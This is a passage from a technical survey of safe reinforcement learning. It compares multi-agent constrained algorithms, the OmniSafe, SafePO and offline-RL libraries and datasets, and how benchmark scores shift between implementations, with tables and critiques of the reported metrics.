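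SS-MARL's policy update resembles MACPO's but adds a recovery step for agents with more than one cost. The step reduces all the costs that are over their limits together, weighting each in proportion to e^P, where P is the amount by which that cost exceeds its limit. If an agent exceeds one limit by 2 and another by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

The next table shows collisions per agent and, in brackets, the share of 100 test runs in which all agents reached their goals. The collision figures are based on reading the published costs as team totals, which fits the paper's statement that SS-MARL met its limit with nine agents.

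| Algorithm | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | 0.69 (100%) | 0.69 (93%) | 0.78 (3%) |
| InforMARL | 1.31 (98%) | 1.94 (52%) | 1.56 (0%) |
| MACPO | 2.57 (87%) | 3.92 (0%) | 4.24 (0%) |
| MAPPO, fixed penalty | 3.47 (96%) | 2.31 (6%) | 4.23 (0%) |

InforMARL also uses a graph network but handles collisions through a fixed penalty in the reward. Du and colleagues report that a larger penalty made neither InforMARL nor MAPPO safer and stopped both from learning the task. MACPO did worse than SS-MARL even though it received information about the whole scene. The two use nearly the same constrained update, so most of the gap probably comes from SS-MARL's graph network.

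With nine agents, SS-MARL still had few collisions, but almost no run succeeded. Longer episodes seem to help. Du and colleagues doubled the episode length to 200 steps and ran the policy trained with three agents on up to 96. Even with 96 agents, more than 90% of runs succeeded, with fewer than five collisions per agent. The original limit corresponds to two collisions in 200 steps, so this result shows that many agents can still reach their goals together, but not that they stay within the limit. No vehicle collided in two hardware tests, one with three miniature vehicles and one with six.

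None of these numbers can be added to the Safety-Gymnasium table. SS-MARL's tasks involve collisions between simple moving points, and its cost limit is 1 instead of 25. MACPO is the only algorithm with a cost constraint that appears in both comparisons, and SS-MARL's comparison uses a version of it with memory.

### Allowing no violations

A limit of one collision is still too loose for many real robots. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) require every agent to satisfy a state-wise constraint at every step. They argue that Lagrangian methods become unstable when the cost limit is zero. Cost can't be below zero, so the multiplier never falls, and as it grows, any remaining violation causes larger changes to the policy.

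Their algorithm, Def-MARL, uses the epigraph form of the problem. Let L(π) be the loss, which is the negative of the reward, and h(π) the worst violation by any agent at any step, with h ≤ 0 meaning safe. Def-MARL chooses a target z for the loss and solves two problems:

inner: for a given z, find the policy that minimises max(h(π), L(π) − z)

outer: find the smallest z for which that minimum is zero or below

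Suppose a team can choose between a direct route with a loss of 10 and a violation of h = 0.2, and a detour with a loss of 14 and h = −0.1. With a target of z = 12, the direct route scores 0.2 and the detour scores 2. Both scores are above zero, so no safe policy reaches the target. With z = 14, the detour scores 0, so 14 is the lowest target a safe policy can reach, and the team takes the detour. Because z is subtracted from the loss, changing it doesn't enlarge the updates as a growing multiplier does.

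The policies train together for different values of z. Once deployed, each agent solves the outer problem for itself, using its own observations and messages from agents within range. It can do this because the team's worst violation is the largest of the individual agents' violations.

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight tasks from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and the particle simulator that Safe MPE is based on. They report that it was as safe as the most conservative baseline and performed as well as the most aggressive one. It used the same settings on every task, while the penalty and Lagrangian baselines needed different settings for different tasks. In two tasks with real Crazyflie drones, Def-MARL completed every run safely, while model predictive control either got stuck or behaved unsafely.

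These tests overlap with Gu and colleagues' suite but use a different measure of success. On 6x1 HalfCheetah in Safety-Gymnasium, MAPPO-Lag's average cost was 0.61, far below the limit of 25, but that result would fail under a rule that allows no violations.

### Agents that warn each other

Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, come closest to repeating the Safety-Gymnasium comparison, with the same cost limit of 25 and baselines from SafePO. They suspect that many violations happen because agents don't know each other's intentions, and that a Lagrangian penalty responds too late. In Co2PO, each agent predicts whether it will incur a cost in the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard, summarizing its state and giving its intended movement, its risk and whether it will give way. Other agents each read up to three messages before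 acting. A Lagrange multiplier still enforces the cost limit.

Four of their seven tasks also appear in the Safety-Gymnasium results. Each cell gives reward and cost at the end of training, before normalisation:

| Task | MAPPO-Lag, Ji | MAPPO-Lag, Patel | MACPO, Ji | MACPO, Patel | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x3 HalfCheetah | 1,751 / 0.3 | 1,882 / 1.1 | 2,470 / 32.1 | 657 / 0.5 | 2,018 / 15.2 |
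| 6x1 HalfCheetah | 1,439 / 0.6 | 1,754 / 2.2 | 1,831 / 9.3 | 1,159 / 25.3 | 1,829 / 8.9 |
| 2x4 Ant | 2,423 / 0.0 | 1,038 / 1.4 | 2,169 / 3.4 | 378 / 0.5 | 1,330 / 13.8 |
| 4x2 Ant | 2,171 / 0.0 | 1,253 / 1.5 | 2,172 / 0.2 | 459 / 1.5 | 1,308 / 11.3 |

In Patel and Truong's own experiment, Co2PO earned more reward than both baselines on all four tasks and finished within the limit. Its best policies within the limit earned 6.5% to 7.9% more than MAPPO-Lag's. Removing the blackboard lowered this reward from 2,054 to 1,907 on 2x3 HalfCheetah and from 1,468 to 1,365 on Ant. Both results are about the level of MAPPO-Lag, so the messages appear to account for the gain. Posting at every step did worse than posting only when risk was high.

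However, Co2PO was less safe during training. Its average cost peaked at between 126 and 154, compared with 4 or less for MAPPO-Lag, and between 29% and 45% of its evaluation episodes exceeded the limit. These percentages probably cover all of training, since MACPO exceeded the limit in only 1% of episodes on 6x1 HalfCheetah despite a final cost just above 25.

Co2PO's advantage holds only against the baselines trained alongside it. On both Ant tasks, Ji and colleagues' MAPPO-Lag earned far more reward than Co2PO, at zero cost. MACPO's reward on 2x3 HalfCheetah is almost four times as high in one of the two papers as in the other. Training length may explain part of these differences, because even unconstrained MAPPO earned much less in the later experiments. Patel and Truong also used a discount factor of 0.96 and 256 units per hidden layer for MAPPO-Lag, compared with 0.99 and 128 in Ji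 and colleagues' tests.

The other three tasks are MultiGoal tasks with Ant robots. Level 0 has no cost, so Co2PO's higher reward than MAPPO-Lag there is no evidence about safety. At levels 1 and 2, every algorithm ended far above the limit:

| Algorithm | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 2 reward | Level 2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.66 | 78.2 | 1.60 | 83.5 |
| HAPPO | 8.84 | 47.4 | 3.72 | 86.6 |
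| MAPPO-Lag | 1.93 | 56.3 | 1.17 | 76.3 |
| MACPO | −0.12 | 76.5 | −0.07 | 59.4 |
| Co2PO | 2.59 | 78.8 | 1.11 | 71.3 |

At level 1, HAPPO had the lowest cost and the highest reward, although it does not take cost into account. At level 2, MACPO had the lowest cost but earned no reward. These results come from three seeds and a short training run, so the constrained algorithms might still meet the limit eventually. But MAPPO-Lag, which had a near-perfect record with agents in one body, did worse with separate robots.

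## OmniSafe and other algorithm libraries, 2023 to 2026

Patel and Truong took MAPPO-Lag from SafePO, the library Safety-Gymnasium's designers used, but ran it with different settings. A library supplies the code that every comparison needs to run the simulator, store experience, build networks, log scores and test the finished policy. If two algorithms share this code, their scores won't differ just because one programmer averaged cost over 10 episodes and another over 100. The user still chooses the tasks, cost limit, training length and each algorithm's settings, so a badly tuned baseline remains weak in any library.

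OpenAI released code for safe reinforcement learning algorithms, called Safety Starter Agents, with Safety Gym. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI never updated it. The paper's introduction adds that most safe algorithms had no public code, which could lead to faulty implementations and unfair comparisons. The OmniSafe library, built as a replacement, comes from the same Peking University group as Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO.

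### How OmniSafe is built

OmniSafe separates the learning algorithm from the task, and data pass through five parts in a loop:

1. One or more copies of the simulator produce observations, rewards and costs.
2. An environment wrapper restarts finished episodes and can rescale the observations.
3. An adapter arranges the data in the form that the algorithm needs.
4. The learner stores the data and updates the policy, along with two networks that predict future reward and future cost.
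5. An action wrapper converts the policy's output into commands that the robot can carry out.

An adapter can change the problem the learner has to solve, while a wrapper changes a detail of the exchange with the simulator. The Sauté adapter, for example, adds the cost budget to the observation and the penalty to the reward before the data reach the learner, so PPO's code stays the same.

An adapter can also change what a score means. OmniSafe includes versions of PPO and TRPO that end an episode once its cost reaches the limit. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* score tables, this version of PPO has an average cost of 25.00 on CarButton1, with a standard deviation of zero. According to a footnote in an earlier version of the paper, *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the stopping rule causes such figures. PPO-Lag's cost of 55.5 on the same task comes from full-length episodes,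 so the two costs are not comparable.

The reward is more informative. Ordinary PPO earned 17.51 on CarButton1 at a cost of 374. If reward and cost build up steadily, ending its episodes at a cost of 25 would leave a reward of about 1.2. The version trained with early stopping earned 4.47, so it had learned to collect more reward before reaching the cost limit.

### One run, from configuration to result table

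The documentation's example trains CPO on PointGoal1. A short configuration sets the total number of steps (10 million), the steps between updates (20,000), the number of simulator copies (one), the number of processes (one) and where to log the results. The library uses defaults for all other settings, including a cost limit of 25. Users can start the same run with a few lines of Python or from the command line.

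These settings give 500 rounds of training, each with about 20 episodes. In each round, OmniSafe runs the current policy, estimates the reward and cost advantages, takes a CPO step and logs the scores. It also saves copies of the policy, which a separate script can test on new episodes or record on video after training.

One run covers one seed. For a full comparison, the user gives the experiment grid a list of algorithms, tasks and seeds, and the grid trains every combination. The published script lists 20 algorithms, six velocity tasks and five seeds, for a total of 600 runs and 6 billion simulated steps. A comment in the script recommends CPUs over GPUs because the published scores came from CPUs. OmniSafe's *Experiment Grid* gives a smaller example that plots the mean and standard deviation over three seeds for PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag.

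In the result table, CPO on PointGoal1 has a reward of 20.46 ± 1.38 and a cost of 28.84 ± 7.76, so its average cost is slightly over the limit.

The ± figures probably don't measure the same thing throughout the table. On CarGoal1, four unconstrained algorithms have almost the same average cost, between 55 and 59. Their standard deviations are 42 for PPO and 48 for plain policy gradient, but only 13 for TRPO and 10 for natural policy gradient. This fits what we would expect if the two larger figures measure the spread between single episodes and the two smaller ones measure the spread between averages of about ten episodes. Readers therefore can't use these figures to judge which algorithm is more consistent.

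### Algorithm families and parallel training

The README file that Ecosyste.ms reproduces lists 32 safe algorithms:

| Family | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Lagrangian, plain update | PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, RCPO, PDO |
| Lagrangian, PID control | CPPO-PID, TRPO-PID |
| Constrained or projected updates | CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP |
| Penalty functions | P3O, IPO |
| Switching between raising reward and lowering cost | OnCRPO |
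| Reusing old experience | DDPG, TD3 and SAC, each with a plain or PID-controlled multiplier |
| Planning with a learned model | SafeLOOP, CCEPETS, RCEPETS, CAPPETS |
| Learning from recorded data | BCQ-Lag, C-CRR, COptiDICE |
| Changing the problem | Sauté, Simmer and early termination, each with PPO or TRPO |

The 2023 paper also lists two model-based methods, LAMBDA (a baseline in SafeDreamer) and SMBPO. Their boxes are unticked in the README, so users should check the code before relying on the paper's list.

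Ji and colleagues checked their code by comparing its unconstrained algorithms with those in two general-purpose libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. Their code used the same settings on all six velocity tasks, while Stable-Baselines3 had separate settings for each. This comparison tests PPO and the other base algorithms, but not the code that handles cost. Ji and colleagues say that tests confirmed the safe algorithms were consistent with the original papers.

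OmniSafe can also spread a single run over several processes. Each process collects its own experience and computes a gradient, then they average their gradients and synchronise their networks. Four processes running five episodes each could collect the usual 20 episodes in roughly a quarter of the time. The experiment grid instead trains separate policies in parallel.

### Cost during training

OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots episode reward and cost during training for PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID, CUP and PPO with Sauté on four tasks, over 10 million steps and five seeds. The plots compare how large the violations were and how often cost stayed within the limit.

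PPO-Lag favored higher rewards but had larger extremes in cost and more episodes over the limit. PID control markedly reduced the extremes, CUP kept the distribution of costs below the limit, and Sauté had smaller extremes and a safer distribution. In a second set of plots, P3O earned slightly less reward than PPO-Lag, but its cost oscillated less. PCPO was similarly more conservative than CPO.

The plots leave out all points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which weakens the evidence about extremes. If cost averaged 25 with a standard deviation of 40, the plots would omit every episode with a cost above 145. The case study also calls its four tasks representative without giving a reason for choosing them.

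The final scores in OmniSafe's tables suggest that the choice of tasks matters. These are the results on the eight navigation tasks there, which are Goal and Button at levels 1 and 2 with the Point and Car robots:

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | Within it, with at least 25% of PPO's reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 3 | 1 | 32.6 |
| CPPO-PID | 2 | 0 | 30.2 |
| CUP | 1 | 1 | 78.6 |
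| PPO with Sauté | 6 | 1 | 26.2 |

CUP met the limit on all six velocity tasks but on only one navigation task, and its average cost on CarButton2 was 173.68. CPPO-PID earned less reward than PPO-Lag on all eight navigation tasks, so its steadier training did not produce better final policies. Sauté was within the limit most often, largely because the agent did very little. On five of the six tasks where it met the limit, it earned less than a quarter of PPO's reward.

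### SafePO: one file per algorithm

SafePO keeps each algorithm in its own file. A researcher can read all of PPO-Lag in one place, including how it collects data and updates the Lagrange multiplier, and can change a copy without affecting CPO. In OmniSafe, PPO inherits most of its code from the simpler policy gradient algorithm. Someone who knows that algorithm has little new code to read, but a newcomer has to read several files to follow the program.

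The disadvantage of separate files is repeated code. If a programmer corrects a mistake in SafePO's PPO-Lag but overlooks the same mistake in CUP, the two algorithms will differ in a way unrelated to their methods. In OmniSafe, a correction to the shared code reaches every algorithm that inherits it. A mistake in that code also affects all of them, and may go unnoticed because no algorithm stands out.

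OmniSafe's *Features* compares the library with SafePO as of 2024. Both support GPUs and several simulators at once. SafePO lacks OmniSafe's command line, tutorials, statistics tools and support for custom environments. Automated tests run 97% of OmniSafe's code and 91% of SafePO's, but this doesn't show that the algorithms learn as they should. The OmniSafe team chose the features, and none covers SafePO's main advantage, which is that its algorithms are easier to follow in the code.

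### Recorded data: FSRL, DSRL and OSRL

All the training described so far lets the agent make mistakes in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience, which would suit a car that can't explore on public roads. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents three packages for this. FSRL trains policies to produce the data, DSRL provides the datasets, and OSRL contains algorithms that learn from them.

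FSRL includes CPO, FOCOPS, CVPO, and Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO, DDPG and SAC. All its Lagrangian methods use PID control, so FSRL's "PPOLagrangian" is closer to OmniSafe's CPPO-PID than to its PPO-Lag. The plots in FSRL's *Benchmarks* show training results with default settings, averaged over three seeds.

To produce a dataset, Liu and colleagues gradually raised or lowered the cost limit while a policy trained, and recorded the episodes. They also kept the policies' actions fairly random, so that behaviour stayed varied as the limit changed. After combining the results of different algorithms and settings, they plotted each episode by its total reward and total cost and thinned out the crowded areas. The result was 38 datasets with about 75,000 episodes in all:

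| Source | Datasets | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | 40,310 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | 11,399 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 |

Bullet-Safety-Gym is a similar suite with shorter episodes and a different physics engine. DSRL stores the observations before and after each step, along with the action, reward, cost and two markers for the end of an episode.

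The MetaDrive datasets combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities. Cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Liu and colleagues varied the driving by adjusting how aggressively the recorded car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance from the car ahead. At least some of the driving data therefore came from a fixed rule rather than a trained policy.

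Three filters can make the datasets harder:

- The density filter removes episodes to test how well an algorithm learns from less data.
- The discarding filter removes a chosen range of rewards and costs. Removing the well-rewarded episodes among the low-cost ones creates a "tempting" dataset, in which high reward appears only with high cost.
- The noise filter changes the totals of some high-cost episodes so that they appear safe and well rewarded. An algorithm that trusts them learns dangerous behaviour.

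The filters remove or change the same episodes every time for a given setting, so different groups can test on identical data.

### What the offline algorithms learned

Liu and colleagues compared seven algorithms. BC-All imitates every recorded episode, while BC-Safe imitates only those within the cost limit. CDT (Constrained Decision Transformer) is a sequence model that receives a target reward and cost and predicts actions to meet them. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag learn the value of actions, stay close to the recorded behaviour and penalise cost with a weight that a PID controller adjusts. CPQ also learns values, but treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. COptiDICE reweights the recorded steps to resemble the behaviour of a better policy.

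Each algorithm trained with three cost limits and three seeds. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. Normalised reward has a different meaning here: 0 is the lowest reward recorded for the task and 1 the highest. Normalised cost is still cost divided by the limit, averaged over the three limits. The last three columns show average reward and cost:

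| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit, of 38 | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 7 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 31 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
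| CPQ | 20 | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

Liu and colleagues write that CDT generally earns more reward while staying safe, and that it outperforms BC-Safe on most tasks. CDT did earn more reward on average than BC-Safe in all three suites, but it met the limit on ten fewer tasks. Under the 2019 rule that puts safety first, CDT beats BC-Safe on 18 tasks and loses on 15. They tie on one task, and both exceed the limit on the other four. BC-Safe is therefore a strong method, even though it only copies the safe episodes.

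The methods that learn values were erratic. CPQ's normalised cost was 12.51 on CarButton2, but in MetaDrive it had almost no cost and an average reward below that of the worst recorded drive. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating cost. An online Lagrangian method can run its policy and measure the cost, whereas an offline method can only estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the penalty disappears and the agent takes unsafe actions, while an estimate that is too high makes the agent barely act.

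Most algorithms became safer with more data. CDT handled small datasets well, while BCQ-Lag and CPQ were more sensitive to dataset size. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, tempting datasets usually led to higher reward and higher cost. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ lost reward and incurred more cost when up to 10% false episodes were added.

The recordings also contain lucky episodes. In a Goal task, the random layout may leave a clear path to the goal, so a policy can earn a high reward and zero cost without having learned to avoid hazards. An agent that copies this episode may drive through the hazards in the next layout.

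The choice of tasks also affected the results. Many algorithms stayed safe on Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle tasks but not on Safety-Gymnasium's, although the two are defined almost identically. With the Car robot, CDT's normalised cost was 0.95 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 1.73 in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues suggest that shorter episodes make training easier.

The algorithms were tuned by running them in the simulator, to show each at its best. A user with only recorded data can't do this and would probably get lower scores. All the algorithms except CDT must be retrained whenever the limit changes.

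### Use and upkeep

OmniSafe's README lists six papers from 2023 and 2024 that used the library. Later work that used it includes the 2026 study of ADRC. With a library, researchers testing a new method don't have to program every competing method from scratch.

The libraries need maintenance to keep from becoming outdated, as OpenAI's code did. OmniSafe's developers say they limit its dependence on other software for this reason, but it still needs PyTorch, and its published scores come from Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its README lists Python 3.8 to 3.10 as tested, and Python's developers have since ended support for 3.8 and 3.9. DSRL has a single release on the Python Package Index, 0.1.0.

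Old scores can also mislead after a library changes. The 2023 paper gives TRPO with Simmer a reward of 0.24 on CarGoal1, which suggests that the method barely worked on this task, but the later documentation gives 15.08, with average cost still within the limit. A change log on the website of Safety CLI, a software security company, lists a correction to Simmer's performance and settings, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

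When many papers rely on one group's defaults, they also share any flaws in them. If the default settings for PPO-Lag are poor, every new method tested against them looks better than it should, and repeating the test with the same code and settings doesn't independently confirm the result. The Peking University group also has an interest in some of the results, because several of its members helped develop CUP. CUP's poor navigation scores in OmniSafe's own tables give no sign that the group favoured it, but another group would still need to tune the algorithms separately to show how much the rankings depend on the defaults.

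## The same algorithm in different code

Researchers can measure how much a library affects scores by running the same algorithm from several libraries on the same tasks. Ji and colleagues did this when they presented SafePO. They compared its CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag with OpenAI's 2019 code, and its FOCOPS with the code written by that algorithm's designers. They also compared CPO and TRPO-Lag with RL-Safety-Algorithms, a smaller library. The tests covered four navigation tasks and six velocity tasks, with a cost limit of 25.

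### SafePO against older code

The table gives normalised reward and normalised cost on the navigation tasks:

| Algorithm | Code | CarButton1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.08 / 1.75 | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| CPO | OpenAI | 0.34 / 3.65 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.81 / 1.99 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | −0.06 / 3.30 | 0.46 / 1.25 | 0.03 / 3.25 | 0.28 / 2.05 |
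| TRPO-Lag | SafePO | −0.04 / 1.08 | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.27 / 1.29 | 0.72 / 0.91 |
| TRPO-Lag | OpenAI | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 1.04 | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| TRPO-Lag | RL-Safety-Algorithms | −0.05 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.04 / 0.87 | 0.33 / 0.72 |
| PPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.01 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.22 / 1.32 | 0.47 / 1.50 |
| PPO-Lag | OpenAI | 0.02 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.96 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
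| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.04 / 1.21 | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.25 / 1.53 | 0.56 / 1.32 |
| FOCOPS | its designers | 0.53 / 6.02 | 0.79 / 2.45 | 0.70 / 3.74 | 0.81 / 1.53 |

On PointGoal1, CPO had about 27 unsafe steps per episode in SafePO and about 50 in both OpenAI's library and RL-Safety-Algorithms. OpenAI's version earned 81% of PPO's reward, while the RL-Safety-Algorithms version earned 28%. The gap was larger for FOCOPS on CarButton1, where the original code earned about half of PPO's reward with 150 unsafe steps per episode and SafePO's version earned almost nothing with 30.

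CPO's poor result in 2019 came from OpenAI's code. On the four navigation tasks, CPO's average excess over the limit is about 70% smaller in SafePO than in OpenAI's version. Its average reward is also lower, at 44% of PPO's in SafePO compared with 70% in OpenAI's version. So a good part of CPO's failure in Safety Gym may have come from one implementation and its settings, although CPO exceeded the limit on all four tasks in all three libraries.

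On the velocity tasks, the choice of code affected reward more than the choice of algorithm. CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag averaged 54% to 57% of PPO's reward in SafePO and 30% to 32% in OpenAI's code. Much of this gap comes from the Humanoid robot, where all three algorithms earned about 71% of PPO's reward in SafePO and 7% or less in OpenAI's code.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Ji and colleagues had an interest in showing that SafePO works well, and their published settings cover only SafePO, so the other libraries may have run with settings that didn't suit these tasks. They also don't say whether they divided the other libraries' rewards by the reward of SafePO's PPO or of each library's own PPO. This ambiguity doesn't affect the costs, because the cost limit is always 25.

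### The summary ratio

Ji and colleagues summarise each column of their table with a ratio, AvgR/AvgC, which is the average normalised reward over the ten tasks divided by the average normalised cost. SafePO has the highest ratio for all four algorithms, and they conclude that it matches or outperforms the existing implementations.

The ratio rewards cost reductions that have no value under a CMDP. A policy with reward 0.70 and cost 0.95 meets the limit and scores 0.74, while an almost motionless policy with reward 0.10 and cost 0.05 scores 2.0. The next table shows the ratio with two measures of whether each program met the limit. As before, the average excess counts tasks within the limit as zero.

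| Algorithm | Code | Average reward | AvgR/AvgC | Tasks within the limit, of 10 | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.50 | 0.56 | 6 | 0.21 |
| CPO | OpenAI | 0.46 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.82 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.25 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.52 | 0.51 | 5 | 0.19 |
| TRPO-Lag | OpenAI | 0.35 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.08 |
| TRPO-Lag | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.38 | 0.46 | 8 | 0.04 |
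| PPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.44 | 0.64 | 7 | 0.09 |
| PPO-Lag | OpenAI | 0.32 | 0.41 | 8 | 0.04 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.47 | 0.52 | 6 | 0.14 |
| FOCOPS | its designers | 0.64 | 0.39 | 6 | 0.97 |

SafePO's CPO is clearly the best of the three versions. SafePO's two Lagrangian methods, however, met the limit less often than the older versions and exceeded it by more. The problem is plainest on PointGoal1, where PPO-Lag earned a reward of 0.66 in OpenAI's code and 0.47 in SafePO. OpenAI's version also met the limit, with a cost of 0.77, while SafePO's exceeded it at 1.50. Over all ten tasks, SafePO's PPO-Lag still has the higher ratio.

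Counting every cost below the limit as 1 would stop the ratio from rewarding inactivity. SafePO would still lead for all four algorithms, but for PPO-Lag its advantage over OpenAI's code would shrink from 56% to 32%. The remaining advantage comes from higher reward on the velocity tasks, which can offset violations elsewhere when the score is a ratio. Under the 2019 rule, which ranks any agent within the limit above any agent that exceeds it, OpenAI's PPO-Lag wins five tasks, including all four navigation tasks, and SafePO's wins four. Both exceed the limit on the remaining task, Swimmer.

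The table also contains at least one error. It lists a normalised cost of 0.68 for SafePO's FOCOPS on Walker2d, but the raw cost of 3.93 in the same paper's appendix normalises to 0.16. With the appendix's value, the ratio for SafePO's FOCOPS would be 0.56.

### OmniSafe against SafePO

OmniSafe and SafePO come from the same group, and both report results on Safety-Gymnasium with a limit of 25. Their unconstrained PPO agents earned similar rewards, for example 25.4 and 26.3 on PointGoal1, so normalised scores from the two are reasonably comparable. The table below gives some of these, calculated from OmniSafe's official results:

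| Task | Algorithm | OmniSafe | SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.91 |
| CarGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 0.81 / 1.07 | 0.82 / 1.09 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 0.80 / 1.15 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 0.51 / 1.03 | 0.47 / 1.50 |
| PointButton1 | PPO-Lag | 0.17 / 0.83 | 0.22 / 1.32 |
| CarButton1 | PPO-Lag | 0.02 / 2.22 | 0.01 / 0.47 |
| CarGoal1 | CUP | 0.18 / 1.44 | 0.19 / 0.63 |
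| CarGoal1 | CPPO-PID | 0.32 / 1.23 | 0.03 / 2.47 |

In these rows, TRPO-Lag and CPO each get very similar results in the two libraries, but PPO-Lag does not. PPO-Lag meets the limit on PointButton1 in OmniSafe and exceeds it in SafePO, while the reverse is true on CarButton1. CPPO-PID exceeds the limit on CarGoal1 in both libraries, but SafePO's version has twice the cost and almost no reward.

The same pattern holds for all eight safe algorithms that the two libraries share. Both tables include four level 1 tasks for Point and Car, which gives 32 pairs of results. In six pairs, one library meets the limit and the other exceeds it. Only one of these six involves a TRPO-based method (TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO or PCPO). Average cost differs between the libraries by 3.1 unsafe steps per episode for these four methods, and by 12.4 for the other four (PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID, CUP and FOCOPS).

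The close agreement between the TRPO-based results is probably not independent evidence that both programs are correct, because the results agree more closely than separate experiments should. If OmniSafe's ± figures measure differences between runs, and its averages come from five runs and SafePO's from three, chance alone would make the costs differ by almost 10 on average. Yet TRPO-Lag fails with the Humanoid robot at nearly the same average cost in both, 59.56 in OmniSafe, with a standard deviation of 117, and 59.85 in SafePO. The group probably reused some trained policies for both tables, or ran nearly the same code with the same seeds.

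Checks by other groups are more informative, but those groups have mostly used the same libraries. Bradie, Haas and colleagues, a student team at Carleton College, trained standard and constrained algorithms on a driving-like task and a running humanoid. They found that the constrained agents still learned and violated the constraints less, which supports the general claim that constrained training works. But the team ran everything through OmniSafe, so an error in OmniSafe's code would have affected its results too. Patel and Truong took their multi-agent baselines from SafePO but got results very different from SafePO's published scores, which suggests that settings can matter as much as code.

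### PPO and TRPO without constraints

Some of the differences have nothing to do with cost. These are the average rewards from OmniSafe's comparison with Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3 on the six velocity tasks:

| Robot | PPO: OmniSafe | PPO: Tianshou | PPO: Stable-Baselines3 | TRPO: OmniSafe | TRPO: Tianshou | TRPO: Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 | 4,362 | 2,521 | 3,234 |
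| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 | 3,313 | 4,256 | 7,185 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 | 2,698 | 1,347 | 2,467 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 677 | 763 | 1,462 | 749 | 2,828 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 | 105 | 37 | 259 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 | 3,748 | 3,304 | 4,100 | 3,373 | 4,228 |

PPO's reward on Hopper is more than three times as high in one library as in another, and on Swimmer it is seven times as high. The ranking of PPO and TRPO also differs between libraries. TRPO scored higher on five of the six tasks in Stable-Baselines3, four in OmniSafe and only one in Tianshou. Many of the standard deviations are large, some at least half the average, so a few of these reversals may be due to chance. Tianshou's TRPO score on Walker2d may be a copying error, because the same average, 3,372.59, is listed for the library's natural policy gradient algorithm.

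Libraries can agree, however. In OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, which compares algorithms that reuse old experience, SAC's rewards in OmniSafe and Tianshou are within about 11% of each other on all six tasks. But for DDPG, an older algorithm, the two libraries' rewards differ by a factor of 12 on Humanoid.

The task-specific settings in Stable-Baselines3 probably explain some of the remaining gaps. On Swimmer, all five Stable-Baselines3 algorithms scored between 210 and 274, while no algorithm in the other two libraries scored above 140. A setting that Stable-Baselines3 changes only for Swimmer would produce this pattern. That setting may be the discount factor, but the tables don't show whether it is.

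The same problem occurs outside safe reinforcement learning. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) reports significant performance differences between good PPO implementations in nine games. It also repeats an earlier study and finds that treating implementations as interchangeable was enough to reverse the result. If unconstrained PPO varies this much, PPO-Lag can vary at least as much, because it contains all of PPO's code plus the code for the multiplier.

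### Differences with a known effect

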